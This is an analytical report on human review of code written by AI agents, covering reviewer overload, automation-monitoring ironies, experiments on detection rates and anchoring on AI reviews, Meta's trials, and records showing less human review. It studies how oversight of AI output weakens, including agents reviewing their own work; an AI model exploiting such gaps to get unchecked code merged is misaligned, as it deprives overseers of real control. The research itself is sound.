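The reviewer could instead read half of the changes properly and approve the rest unread. If she picked that half at random, 28 defects would escape, which is worse than skimming everything. If she could pick a risky half that contained 80% of the defects, about 21 would escape. Selective reading is therefore better only if she can recognise risky changes before reading them, and the gift-card discount looked routine. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for coverage when checking capacity is limited. If machines can check 20% of the work and people can check half of the remainder, together they cover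 60%. The formula doesn't give the error rate of the other 40%.

Bartolucci and Vivo predict that an overloaded reviewer will check fewer drafts and spend less time on each one she checks. They call this rational because every minute spent on one change delays all the others. Their model includes a penalty for mistakes, since escaped errors return to the same team as repair work, but the penalty may be too small to slow her down. In the illustration, halving her reading time saves a twentieth of a day per change and lets through about one extra defect in every 215 changes. She loses time overall only if each of those defects takes her more than about eleven working days to repair. Customers may have lost a great deal of money by then, but their losses don't add to her queue.

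*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that as the gap widens, approval remains a formal requirement, but reviewers rely on substitute signals instead of understanding what they approve. In software, the obvious substitute is passing tests.

### Layers of defence

A final reviewer rarely works alone, and the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model describes how several imperfect checks combine. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that each barrier between a hazard and its victims is like a slice of cheese with holes that open and close at random. Harm occurs when the holes line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes how Reason divided the holes into active failures, which are mistakes by frontline workers, and latent failures, which lie in management decisions or flawed design.

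Tom's approval was an active failure, but two latent failures preceded it. A line in a file had reduced the number of approvers from four to two, and a transfer had left one of those two without current knowledge. Blaming Tom would leave both latent failures in place for the next sale.

If review and staged release miss defects independently, their miss rates can be multiplied. Of 20 defects, a reviewer who misses 40% lets 8 through, and a staged release that misses half of those leaves 4. But suppose that ten of the 20 cause crashes and ten silently charge the wrong amount, and that the release catches every crash and no wrong charges. If the reviewer catches 90% of the crashes and 30% of the wrong charges, which still averages 60%, then 7 defects escape instead of 4, all of them wrong charges. The averages suggest two decent layers, but only the reviewer caught any wrong charges, and missed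 most of them.

Reason's model also focuses on chance rather than deliberate action, so it fits ordinary bugs better than sabotage. An attacker will look for the holes in the defenses and submit a malicious change when they line up.

### The person who checks a machine

Reason's model doesn't explain why a human layer weakens. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) does so for people who supervise automated factories and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks they didn't know how to automate. One of these is to monitor a machine installed because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge asked how people whose judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions could tell which of the machine's decisions to accept, and concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

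Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for more than about half an hour when little happened on the display they were watching. Requiring operators to keep a log did not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, just as a reviewer can click an approval button without taking in the code.

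Reviewers' loss of skill is a slower problem. People retain knowledge by using it and seeing the results, so an expert who only monitors gradually becomes a novice. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A senior engineer who learned payments by writing payments code can review an agent's work today, but her successor may have learned mostly by approving agents' code. Manual operators also came in up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for the plant, while a reviewer opening her thirtieth request of the day has no such preparation.

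The comparison has limits because part of Bainbridge's argument concerns checking a computer in real time, and a code review can usually wait. A reviewer can stop, run the program or ask the author, and she reads something new each time rather than watching a dial that rarely changes. A long queue removes much of this advantage by putting her under time pressure.

A service can become safer even as its reviewer becomes less attentive. Suppose better models cut the share of changes with defects from 2% to 0.5%, and the reviewer, who now rarely finds anything, goes from catching 60% of defects to catching 20%. In every 1,000 changes, she now catches 1 defect instead of 12, but 4 escape instead of 8. If the team also produces four times as many changes, 16 defects escape in the time that 8 used to. Whether the service gets safer then depends on whether quality improves faster than volume grows,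 and the reviewer has little influence on either.

### Assumptions that fail in real review

The constant detection rate in these formulas is probably their least realistic assumption, since the real rate changes with fatigue, familiarity and trust. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), for instance, reports that repeat reviewers of AI agents' pull requests approved more and commented less as they gained experience. The assumed shape of the relationship between reading time and missed defects is also a guess. A reviewer may need twenty minutes to understand a change before she can find anything subtle in it, in which case halving a forty-minute review could remove nearly all of its value for catching the worst defects.

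The queueing formula assumes that changes arrive independently, but agents can open a batch of requests at once, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts. It also assumes that changes wait as long as necessary, but in practice authors give up and changes go stale. Some organisations respond to the queue by taking human reviewers out of the process. A company described in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval, and waiting times for many changes then fell, although human reviewers were no faster.

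Counting escaped defects gives each one equal weight. Suppose 19 of the 20 defects would each cost the shop £1,000 and the last would cost £500,000. A reviewer who stops all 19 small ones catches 95% of the defects but prevents less than 4% of the possible loss. That is a reason to send the best reviewer the riskiest changes, despite the extra load on her.

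## Experiments on what reviewers catch

The 60% detection rate in the calculations above was an assumption. Researchers can measure a real rate by planting defects in a program, giving it to reviewers and counting how many of the defects they report. They then know exactly what each reviewer missed, which a company can't learn from its own records. But these experiments leave out most of the conditions that make a final reviewer's job hard.

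### How much one reviewer finds

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues recruited 29 developers for *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 28 of them working professionals, with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The researchers planted 48 problems in six small programs, such as a maze generator and a to-do list, each in a Java and a Python version. The programs were 75 to 528 lines long and contained one to seven problems each. The researchers left out bugs that would crash the program, because a developer would normally catch those before asking for review.

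The median unaided review took 37 minutes and reported half of the planted problems. Reviewers who started from a review written by ChatGPT found about the same share. Only 12 of the 48 reviews in these two groups reported every planted problem.

About three-quarters of the planted problems in Java and two-thirds in Python affected how easy the code was to maintain, such as duplicated code or documentation that didn't match the program, so the detection rate doesn't quite measure how often reviewers catch dangerous defects. The rest were functional faults. In one, a number converter used base 8 instead of base 16, so it gave wrong answers without any error message, which is the same kind of fault as the gift-card discount.

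Years of programming experience had no detectable effect on whether a reviewer found a given problem. More experienced reviewers were more confident in their reviews, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale for ten extra years of experience. This counts against the idea that seniority alone makes a good final reviewer. It is little evidence about whether expert knowledge of a particular system helps, because the researchers chose programs that any experienced developer could understand.

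A second reader would probably have helped. Three developers separately reviewed the Java number converter unaided, and eight of the issues they raised were at places in the code where only one of them had commented. Not all eight were serious, but the developers clearly looked at different parts of the program.

How the tool presents a change also affects what a reviewer catches. Tufano and colleagues recount an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, in which 106 participants, 72 of them practitioners, reviewed the same files in different orders. Participants were more likely to find a bug in the files they saw first. If a coding agent makes a stray edit to a deployment script and the tool lists that script last, the reviewer is less likely to catch a mistake in it.

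Better information seems to help too. In a tiny experiment, Hanam and colleagues had 11 practitioners and students each review two changes, one of them with a tool that traces which other parts of a program a change affects. Standard review tools leave this information out. With the tool, participants worked quickly and found more bugs.

### When reviewers believe a machine wrote the code

Reviewers might be more suspicious of AI-written code, or they might trust it because it looks tidy. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used only human-written code but told reviewers that an AI tool had written some of it. They did this to separate the effect of believing that AI wrote the code from the effect of the code's quality.

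The 32 practitioners came from 20 organisations and averaged seven years in the industry. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Labels attributed some segments to a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a segment with its label and others saw it without.

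Participants spent longer looking at labelled code, up to 60% longer where the code was more complex. Their eyes moved about the same distance between resting points whether or not the code was labelled, which the researchers take to mean that participants read labelled code no more thoroughly. The extra time may not reflect suspicion, because the label also highlighted the segment on screen and added a prompt. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background.

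The experiment can't show whether the extra time helped reviewers find faults. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files to make the task realistic, but they didn't score whether participants found them, and told them so. They cite an earlier eye-tracking study by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. This is only a correlation, since people may also look longer at a bug because they have already noticed it.

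*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) measured whether developers accepted suggested code revisions. On sites such as GitHub, someone can propose a small revision in answer to a review comment, and another person can accept it with a single click. The study showed 385 developers code of varying complexity, labelled as human or AI. According to the summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), the label had no statistically supported effect on what they accepted, but more complex code led them to accept more incorrect revisions.

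If this carries over to whole pull requests, simplifying changes will improve safety more than telling reviewers which ones a model wrote. It may not carry over, because accepting one small revision is a much narrower task than approving a new checkout feature.

Smaller experiments have had mixed results. Rahman and colleagues report that in a study by Huang and colleagues, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when they were labeled as a machine's work, though the machine was an automated repair tool that predated language models. Tang and colleagues had 28 students check and repair code that a model had actually written. Those who knew its origin put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better on some measures. Khojah and colleagues mention an experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed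 a patch was automated, which is risky if the same model wrote both.

The OWASP and Debian rules seem to allow code authors to vouch for their own AI-assisted work. Perry and colleagues (also summarised by Rahman and colleagues) gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. That assistant is several years out of date and newer models may write safer code, but the overconfidence is a reason not to rely on the author as the only check.

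### Rare defects

Every program in the Tufano and Khojah experiments contained something wrong, whereas only one change in fifty was defective in the earlier illustration. At that rate, a reviewer might review requests for several days without encountering a serious fault.

In studies of visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Someone checking X-ray images of luggage, for example, is more likely to overlook a weapon if almost no bags contain one. A searcher who nearly always finds nothing may stop looking sooner or need stronger evidence before raising an alarm.

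It's plausible that code reviewers behave the same way, and expectation does affect what they catch. Developers who miss a well-known vulnerability can often find it once someone warns them it is there. But the warning also tells them what to look for, so this doesn't isolate the effect of rarity. Code review also differs from luggage screening in ways that could weaken or hide the effect. A reviewer has to work out what the code does before she can judge it. She also finds something to say about naming or style in many sound changes, so she rarely feels that she has found nothing, and she may take those small finds as a sign that she has read carefully.

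A direct test of the low-prevalence effect would give two groups of reviewers the same defective change, placed among mostly sound changes for one group and mostly defective changes for the other. None of the experiments described here does this, so the effect remains a hypothesis for code review. If it applies, the 50% that Tufano and colleagues measured overstates the share of defects that reviewers catch in everyday work.

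### Starting from an AI reviewer's comments

Many final reviewers now open pull requests that already have comments from an AI reviewer. Tufano and colleagues ran an experiment mainly to find out how this affects the human reviewer. Each developer was assigned three programs to review, each under a different condition: unaided, starting from a review by ChatGPT (then running GPT-4), or starting from a review that identified every planted problem. The researchers wrote the reviews for the last condition themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase them, but told participants that they were automatically generated. They analysed 24 reviews from each condition.

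ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews identified a median of 50% in their final reviews, the same as developers who started from scratch. Adding a second reader therefore gave almost none of the expected benefit, since the developer and ChatGPT together should have found about 71% (1 − 0.58 × 0.5) if they had missed problems independently.

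One explanation is that the reviewers and ChatGPT found the same easy problems, in which case the reviewers lost nothing by seeing the comments. The other is anchoring, meaning that the comments drew the reviewers' attention to certain places and away from the rest. Tufano and colleagues favour anchoring and have some evidence for it. Unaided reviewers commented on 484 different lines in total, while those who started from ChatGPT's comments commented on 371. On the Java number converter, three reviewers with ChatGPT's comments raised only three issues at places nobody else mentioned, compared with eight such issues from three unaided reviewers.

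Reviewers who had ChatGPT's comments also added fewer points of their own. They kept about seven of ChatGPT's points and added fewer than five, whereas unaided reviewers reported nearly eight. Part of this drop doesn't indicate worse reviewing, since reviewers didn't need to repeat points ChatGPT had already made.

ChatGPT's review left the estimated odds of finding a planted problem unchanged, but the margin of error runs from roughly half the odds to double, so the experiment is too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm. The extra issues in the AI-assisted reviews were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from one to three, and ChatGPT's additional points averaged 1.6, against 2.2 for the planted problems. ChatGPT's review saved no time and had no significant effect on the reviewers' confidence.

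AI reviewers have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so the condition with the complete review may now be more relevant. Developers kept nearly everything in that review, and their final reviews usually contained all of the planted problems. They still had to check the findings, and took a median of 50 minutes, against 37 for unaided review, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

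But a complete AI review leaves nothing for the human to catch, so the experiment didn't test whether engineers who have read ten correct comments will find the one serious defect the tool missed. A company with a very good AI reviewer needs to know this. Anchoring could be worse in that case, because the engineers have better reasons to trust the tool.

An earlier reader's comments can narrow a reviewer's search without harming it. In an experiment by Spadini and colleagues, which Tufano and colleagues also describe, 85 participants reviewed code with or without existing review comments. The comments helped them find particular types of bug they would otherwise have missed. Pointing a reviewer towards one kind of problem may therefore help when the code contains more problems of that kind, but hurt when the serious defect is of another kind.

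Tufano and colleagues recommend that people read the code first and see the automated review only after submitting their own comments. They didn't test this order, but it would at least make the human's misses more independent of the AI's. The AI comments are usually there before the human starts reviewing, so a team would have to hide them, and its overloaded reviewer would lose whatever help they offer in deciding where to look.

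### An extra reviewer on Meta's riskiest changes

Meta has run randomised trials on its own engineers' daily work, which avoids artificial programs and made-up defects. The trials on risky changes that Paraspatki and colleagues report use a language model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause a production incident. The model reads the code and information such as the title, summary and test plan.

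One trial covered 15,794 changes over five weeks, all from the riskiest 5% by this score. Half went through Meta's normal review. For the other half, the system assigned an additional recommended reviewer. It also warned authors who tried to merge without that person's approval, approval from another highly recommended reviewer, or a plan for rolling the change back safely. Authors could dismiss the warning by giving a reason, but few did.

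A later two-week trial covered 5,372 changes from the riskiest 2.5%. Every change got the additional reviewer and the warning. Meta's older recommendation tool chose that reviewer for half the changes, and the newer, expertise-based tool chose for the rest.

| Outcome | Extra reviewer and warning, compared with normal review | Newer recommendation tool, compared with older tool |
|---|---|---|
| Final version scored below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% | No significant change |
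| Changes abandoned | +13.09% | No significant change |
| Comments | +6.18% | No significant change |
| Rejections | No significant change | No significant change |
| Reviewers' active reading time | +0.97% | +10.79% |
| Time from opening to merge | +0.45% | No significant change |

The percentages are relative. For example, if 30 in every 100 risky changes fell below the threshold under normal review, about 33 would with the extra reviewer and the warning. The 0.45% is the increase in total time from opening a change to merging it, so it measures delay rather than how much work reviewers did.

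The improvement in the risk score is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the score is a model's prediction and the trial didn't measure production incidents. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that better scores and longer discussions may not lead to fewer incidents, and they leave that question to future work.

Authors also had a reason to lower the score, since a change below the threshold no longer needed the additional approval. Many probably lowered it by making the change safer. But an author could perhaps also lower it by rewriting the summary or splitting one risky change into several that each look harmless, and neither would help users much.

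The score does seem to carry some information. Meta says that during a major partner event in 2024 it used the score to let through more than 10,000 changes that a code freeze would once have blocked, "with minimal production impact", but it gives no incident counts for comparison. The score may also sort changes less well once authors start editing them to get a better score.

Even a trial of this size might not have detected a drop in incidents. Suppose that 1% of these risky changes cause an incident. The normal review group would then have about 80 incidents among its 7,981 changes. A 10% reduction would prevent eight, and chance alone often produces a gap that large between two groups.

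Meta assigned an additional person to every change in the treatment group, yet active reading time rose by less than 1%. If the measure adds up the time of everyone who reviewed a change, then either the additional reviewers hardly read the code or the original reviewers read less because someone else was coming. The latter would be a risk identified in the theory of redundancy. If the measure is an average per reviewer, total reading time may have risen a lot without anyone reducing their effort. The paper defines the measure only as the active time that reviewers spent on the change, which could mean either the total or the average.

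It's also unclear whether the reviewer or the warning caused the improvement, because the trial introduced both together. In the later trial comparing recommendation tools, everyone had the warning. The newer tool's reviewers commented about 10% more and accepted about 8% more changes than the older tool's, and reading time rose, but the risk scores didn't change detectably. One would expect this if the warning had mainly caused the earlier improvement, but the later trial was only a third of the size and could easily have missed a small effect.

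More acceptances show that the recommended person responded, but not that they caught anything. A response still matters if the alternative is approval by somebody who doesn't know the code. The rise in abandoned changes is also hard to interpret, since authors may have dropped dangerous changes or given up on sound ones because of the extra trouble.

### Naming one person instead of a team

Meta lets authors send a code change to a whole team for review. Its engineers suspected that this slowed review because each team member left the task to the others, which is known as the bystander effect. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) tested a remedy on 12,500 authors. When an author had assigned only a team, the system assigned a named reviewer, chosen at random from the top three recommendations.

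Changes then spent 11.6% less time in review, counting only time spent waiting for a reviewer or under active review. Reviewers didn't spend significantly less time looking at each change, so the speedup doesn't seem to have come from skimming. One developer objected that the named reviewers would neglect their other requests, but changes that already had a named reviewer didn't slow down significantly.

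The result supports naming a responsible person, at least as a way to stop changes from sitting unread. The trial didn't measure whether named reviewers catch more defects. Picking at random from three candidates also matters, because always naming the top candidate could have sped up review for a while and still made one engineer a bottleneck.

Spreading the work more evenly was harder. In a separate trial with 28,000 authors, Rigby and colleagues moved suggested reviewers down the list if they had spent a lot of time reviewing in the past week. A simulation on 1.2 million past reviews had predicted that the top suggested reviewer's workload would fall by 73%, but in the live trial it fell by 18%, and reviews got no faster.

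The simulation had assumed that authors would take the suggestions. In practice, when the top suggestion was someone with spare time but little relevant experience, authors looked further down the list for an expert. They picked the top suggestion on 20% of changes, down from 30%. Priya's colleagues would probably skip other names to reach her too, so only training a second payments expert would relieve her of many payments reviews.

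### A tired expert with a deadline

These laboratory tasks are very different from reviewing a payments change at five o'clock on a Thursday, before a Friday sale. Tufano and colleagues asked participants not to interrupt a review and to take breaks between programs. Their unaided reviewers spent a median of 37 minutes on one small program, while the busy engineer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed reviews a pull request in about four to six minutes. Khojah and colleagues did set a time limit, but no sale depended on the result and no author was waiting for an answer.

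The laboratory programs also removed the expert's main advantage, which is knowledge of the system. Reviewers didn't need to know how another service handles gift cards, or which of two old refund calculations is still correct. A senior engineer might find far more than half of the serious defects in a system she has worked on for ten years, or she might skim the code because she knows it so well. An experiment with a self-contained maze generator can't show which happens. Meta's trials involved real systems and workloads, but they didn't measure how many defects reviewers missed.

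A company could run a more realistic test by planting harmless defects in its ordinary review queue and recording which ones its experts catch early and late in the day. It would need a reliable way to remove the defects before deployment, and reviewers who had agreed to the test would probably read more carefully for a while. Keeping defects as rare as they are in real work would also make the test very slow. If 2% of changes are defective, a reviewer has to read 2,500 changes to see 50 defective ones. Priya, who currently does fifteen reviews a week, would need more than three years, and the estimate of her detection rate could still be off by 14 percentage points in either direction.

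## What company and repository records show

Company and repository records cover far more changes than any experiment. They show who approved a change, how quickly, whether the reviewer commented, and whether anyone later reverted the change, but not faults that nobody has noticed yet.

### A company told to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without usage limits. It later gave its pull-request history and logs of AI use to Hao He and colleagues. Their paper, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, follows 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

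Developers who took up AI early were already more productive than the rest, so comparing users with non-users would have overstated AI's effect. The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after that developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. If one developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while those colleagues went from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI would be roughly four pull requests a month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

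The researchers made the same kind of comparison for some measures of review and quality, including review time and revert rates. But they had only a single history for the company's overall supply of review, such as the number of reviewers and the share of pull requests they covered. For these, they report simple trends, which can't separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company.

The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 volume, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. By the end, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Substantive reviews, which contain at least one human-written comment, fell from about 39% of pull requests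 to 21%. Silent approvals stayed at around half.

Percentages of a fast-growing total can mislead, so the table below converts them to approximate counts, assuming that the starting percentages and volume are from the same period.

| What happened to the pull request | Before, per 100 pull requests | April 2026, after growth to 310 |
|---|---|---|
| A human reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved it silently | 50 | 146 |
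| No human reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

The number of substantive reviews rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of close attention, and they did not closely review most of the new code.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it closely. The change may have been sound, or an AI reviewer may already have raised her points. The doubled load is also an average that counts all requests, including a growing share that no person reviewed. For the pull requests that people did review, the load per reviewer rose by about 1.6 times.

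Reviewers who did comment took longer to finish. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of substantively reviewed pull requests took about 63 hours or more from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more changes skipped substantive review. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, the AI-authored ones took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge.

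Output gains were similar at every engineering grade, so the senior engineers whom colleagues ask for approval were also adding to the queue. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. If the company's hardest-to-replace experts look after its oldest code, the increase may have affected them less than the averages suggest.

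### Why flat reverts settle so little

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly as substantive review per change halved, even though less review might be expected to let more faulty code through. The merge rate changed fairly little, from 91% to 85%.

That could mean that human comments had never prevented many faults, or that automated review successfully replaced them. But the revert rate would have barely moved even if human review mattered a good deal. Suppose that 2% of changes are defective, that a substantive review stops 60% of the defects in the changes it covers, and that silent approvals stop none. Then about 15.3 defects escape per 1,000 changes at 39% coverage, and 17.5 at 21% coverage. If the team reverts a third of the defective changes that escape, reverts rise from 0.51% of all changes to 0.58%. A small improvement in the AI models would be enough to hide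 that increase.

Volume matters much more in this illustration. The company now makes 3,100 changes in the time it used to take to make 1,000, and about 54 defects escape instead of 15. Customers are affected by the number of faults they meet, which can rise a lot even if the revert rate stays steady.

Counting reverts also misses many faults. If the shop's engineers discover the double gift-card discount after three months, they will probably write a new fix rather than revert the faulty change, because too much later code depends on it. At the company in the study, AI use was associated with a 2.6-fold rise in bug fixes per developer, compared with a 1.8-fold rise in all pull requests. The researchers had no records from the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

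The researchers checked whether developers were unusually busy with fixes after merging AI-authored code. In the following week, those developers opened more fixes and more new features in the same repository, and the two increases were nearly the same. This is mildly reassuring, but the check doesn't count fixes by colleagues and looks no further than two weeks ahead. The researchers conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop and that they can't rule out slower damage, and their evidence supports nothing stronger.

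### The same gap at Meta

Meta, a much larger company, shows a similar imbalance. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that significant lines per human-landed diff rose by 105.9% in a year. Diffs per developer per month rose by 51%, and the company attributes more than 80% of that increase to AI agents. If the two increases apply to the same diffs, each developer now lands about three times as much code as a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting.

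These figures come from Meta's own engineers, who use them to argue for a system that approves some low-risk diffs automatically and so have a reason to stress the gap. A fall in reviews within 24 hours measures only delay. Reviewers who skim can still finish within 24 hours, so the figure doesn't show whether they are reading less carefully, which would be the greater danger.

Faros AI and other firms that sell software for measuring engineering teams publish similar statistics about their customers. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites one widely repeated set, covering more than 10,000 developers, for a 98% increase in merged pull requests and a 91% increase in review time. The direction agrees with the two company studies, but vendor telemetry deserves less weight than either. The customers chose to buy the product, so they may not resemble other companies, and the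 vendor benefits from finding a problem that its product measures. Heavy AI users may also have differed from light users before they had the tools. "Review time" can mean either hours of reading or hours in a queue, which have opposite implications for safety. He and colleagues can't share raw data from the company they studied either, but they describe their method in full and test it against alternatives, and none of them worked for the company.

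### Who gets a review in open AI projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI in the open. It compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. It counted a merged pull request as reviewed if at least one person other than the author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks of its creation.

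People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, about the same share as in early 2024. For pull requests with signs of AI use, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, and in June 2026 it was 71%. The researchers identified AI use from tool signatures in commits, known agent accounts and branch names. Much AI-assisted code has none of these signs, so the comparison group includes some of it.

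The gap in review rates between AI-written and other changes disappears when the researchers weight each project by its number of core contributors instead of its number of pull requests. For example, if a project with 20 core contributors reviews 80 of the 100 AI-written changes it merges, and a project with two reviews 180 of 300, pooling the changes gives a review rate of 65%. Weighting by core contributors gives 78%, because the first project gets ten times the weight of the second. In the actual data for June 2026, the weighted rates were 78.1% for AI-written changes and 78.2% for the rest.

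Both averages are correct. The weighted average suggests that most contributors work on projects that review AI-written changes as often as other changes. The pooled average is the better guide to how much AI-written code is merged without review. The unreviewed code seems to come disproportionately from projects with many changes and few contributors, which are also the projects most likely to depend on a single reviewer.

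The lowest review rates belong to 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in some quarter of the study. Volume is the only criterion, so some of these accounts may not use AI at all, although Bodkin and colleagues call them fleet operators, a name that suggests people running many agents. People reviewed around half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and just under 20% in June 2026. Part of this fall comes from changes in which projects the study covers. In projects that were active throughout, the June figure was 44%.

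A few prolific authors can therefore account for much of the unreviewed code. The study's monthly counts imply that in the second quarter of 2026 these accounts produced 15% of merged pull requests, but about 38% of those merged with no human review. Most of the accounts belong to members or collaborators of a project in the study. A rule against accounts merging their own work would affect them immediately, while telling everyone to review AI-written code more carefully would have little effect on them.

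In early 2024, reviewers left about four comments on the code per thousand lines in the pull requests they reviewed. By June 2026, they left 1.8 on changes without signs of AI and 1.4 on changes with them. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a hint of declining attention, but longer changes explain a good part of the drop. The same data imply that comments per reviewed pull request fell less steeply, from about 1.5 to 1.1, and that AI-written changes received as many as the others. Reviewers appear to give each request slightly less attention, even though each contains much more code.

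### Merged without a word

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, found far less review than that. They compared AI-assisted pull requests that people had submitted to popular GitHub projects with human-written ones from the same projects and period. Of the AI-assisted ones that merged, 79% had no review or comment from any person except the author, compared with about 20% of the human-written ones.

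The researchers also grouped contributors by how much of the project's existing code they had written. Outsiders, who had written none of it, got the most feedback on human-written changes but the least on AI-assisted ones. About 87% of their merged AI-assisted changes had no outside feedback, and the average time to merge was just over four hours, compared with 3.7 days for their human-written changes.

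Somebody with permission to merge had to accept each change, so this finding doesn't necessarily mean that projects accepted strangers' AI-written code unread. Either maintainers looked at the changes without commenting, or many of these "outsiders" had permission to merge their own work. The second explanation is quite plausible because Gao and colleagues measured ownership just before each project's first AI-assisted pull request. A maintainer who joined later therefore counts as an outsider, as does an established developer who uses a second account. The researchers also suspect that many of the changes were easy, but they didn't compare the difficulty of the tasks.

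By contrast, of the 4,751 merged pull requests that agents opened under their own accounts, only 83 lacked human feedback. This difference probably reflects how feedback is counted rather than stricter review. When an agent is the recorded author, comments from the engineer who assigned it the task count as outside feedback. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Duma and colleagues that supports this explanation. It found that people who took part in reviewing AI-generated pull requests were often steering the agent rather than reviewing its code independently. The choice of account determines how many approvals SLSA requires, and it can also determine whether a study finds that nearly all AI-written code gets human attention or that most of it gets none.

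### Who does the extra work

None of these counts shows whether the extra reviewing falls on experts. The most direct evidence comes from an earlier generation of tools. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa et al., 2025) examines open-source projects owned by Microsoft after GitHub released a preview of its Copilot assistant in June 2021. The preview officially supported only some programming languages, so the study compares projects written in those languages with the rest.

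Commits by less active contributors rose by 43.5% and their pull requests by 17.7%, with the least active gaining most. Core contributors reviewed 6.5% more, and their own commits fell by 19%. Pull requests needed 2.4% more rework before they could merge. Xu and colleagues conclude that AI shifted the effort of the people who knew the projects best from writing code to checking it.

The pattern fits the idea that AI makes it easier to submit code than to judge it. But a 6.5% rise in reviewing seems too small to reduce core contributors' output by a fifth, unless each review also took much longer or they were cutting back for other reasons. The researchers knew each project's programming language but not who used Copilot, which at the time could suggest lines of code but not carry out whole tasks. At the company that He and colleagues studied, where newer tools could do whole tasks, senior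 engineers' output rose along with everyone else's. A company can give its senior engineers the same tools and a target to meet, but an open project can't stop newcomers from sending more code, which its few trusted members then have to deal with.

Maintainers can respond by rejecting more contributions. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues, which found that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. Either the contributions got worse or maintainers became less willing to spend time on them, and either change would leave a project with fewer future reviewers.

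AI-written code may also take more discussion once a reviewer engages with it. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on code from agents' accounts than on other code. However, only 6,519 of the conversations involved a human reviewing agents' code, and silent approvals produce no conversation, so the finding covers only changes that someone had already decided to question. At He and colleagues' company, AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision, so the extra discussion didn't necessarily lead to more rework.

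Automated reviewers took over less of this work than their coverage suggests. Between 85% and 87% of conversations started by AI reviewers ended after the first comment. Projects adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggested code changes, compared with 56.5% of those from humans. An AI review on 84% of a company's pull requests is therefore weak evidence that anybody acted on the reviews. Zhong and colleagues found that in 94% of the few cases where an agent reviewed agent-written code, the agent was reviewing its own work. An agent in that position is especially likely to miss the errors it made when writing the code.

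### The number nobody reports

None of these studies reports what share of approvals the busiest few reviewers give, for AI-assisted or other code. That is the most obvious measure of dependence on a few people, and averages can't replace it. If five of a company's 100 reviewers handle half of its pull requests, losing one of the five would be a serious problem, but the average load would be the same if all 100 shared the work equally.

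He and colleagues came close to measuring this. They note that a small number of very high-volume reviewers pulled up the company's averages, so they used medians in their main results. That was sensible for describing an ordinary reviewer, but it means the doubling in silent approvals doesn't show what happened to the few people with the longest queues. They may have skimmed even more, or been the ones still writing comments.

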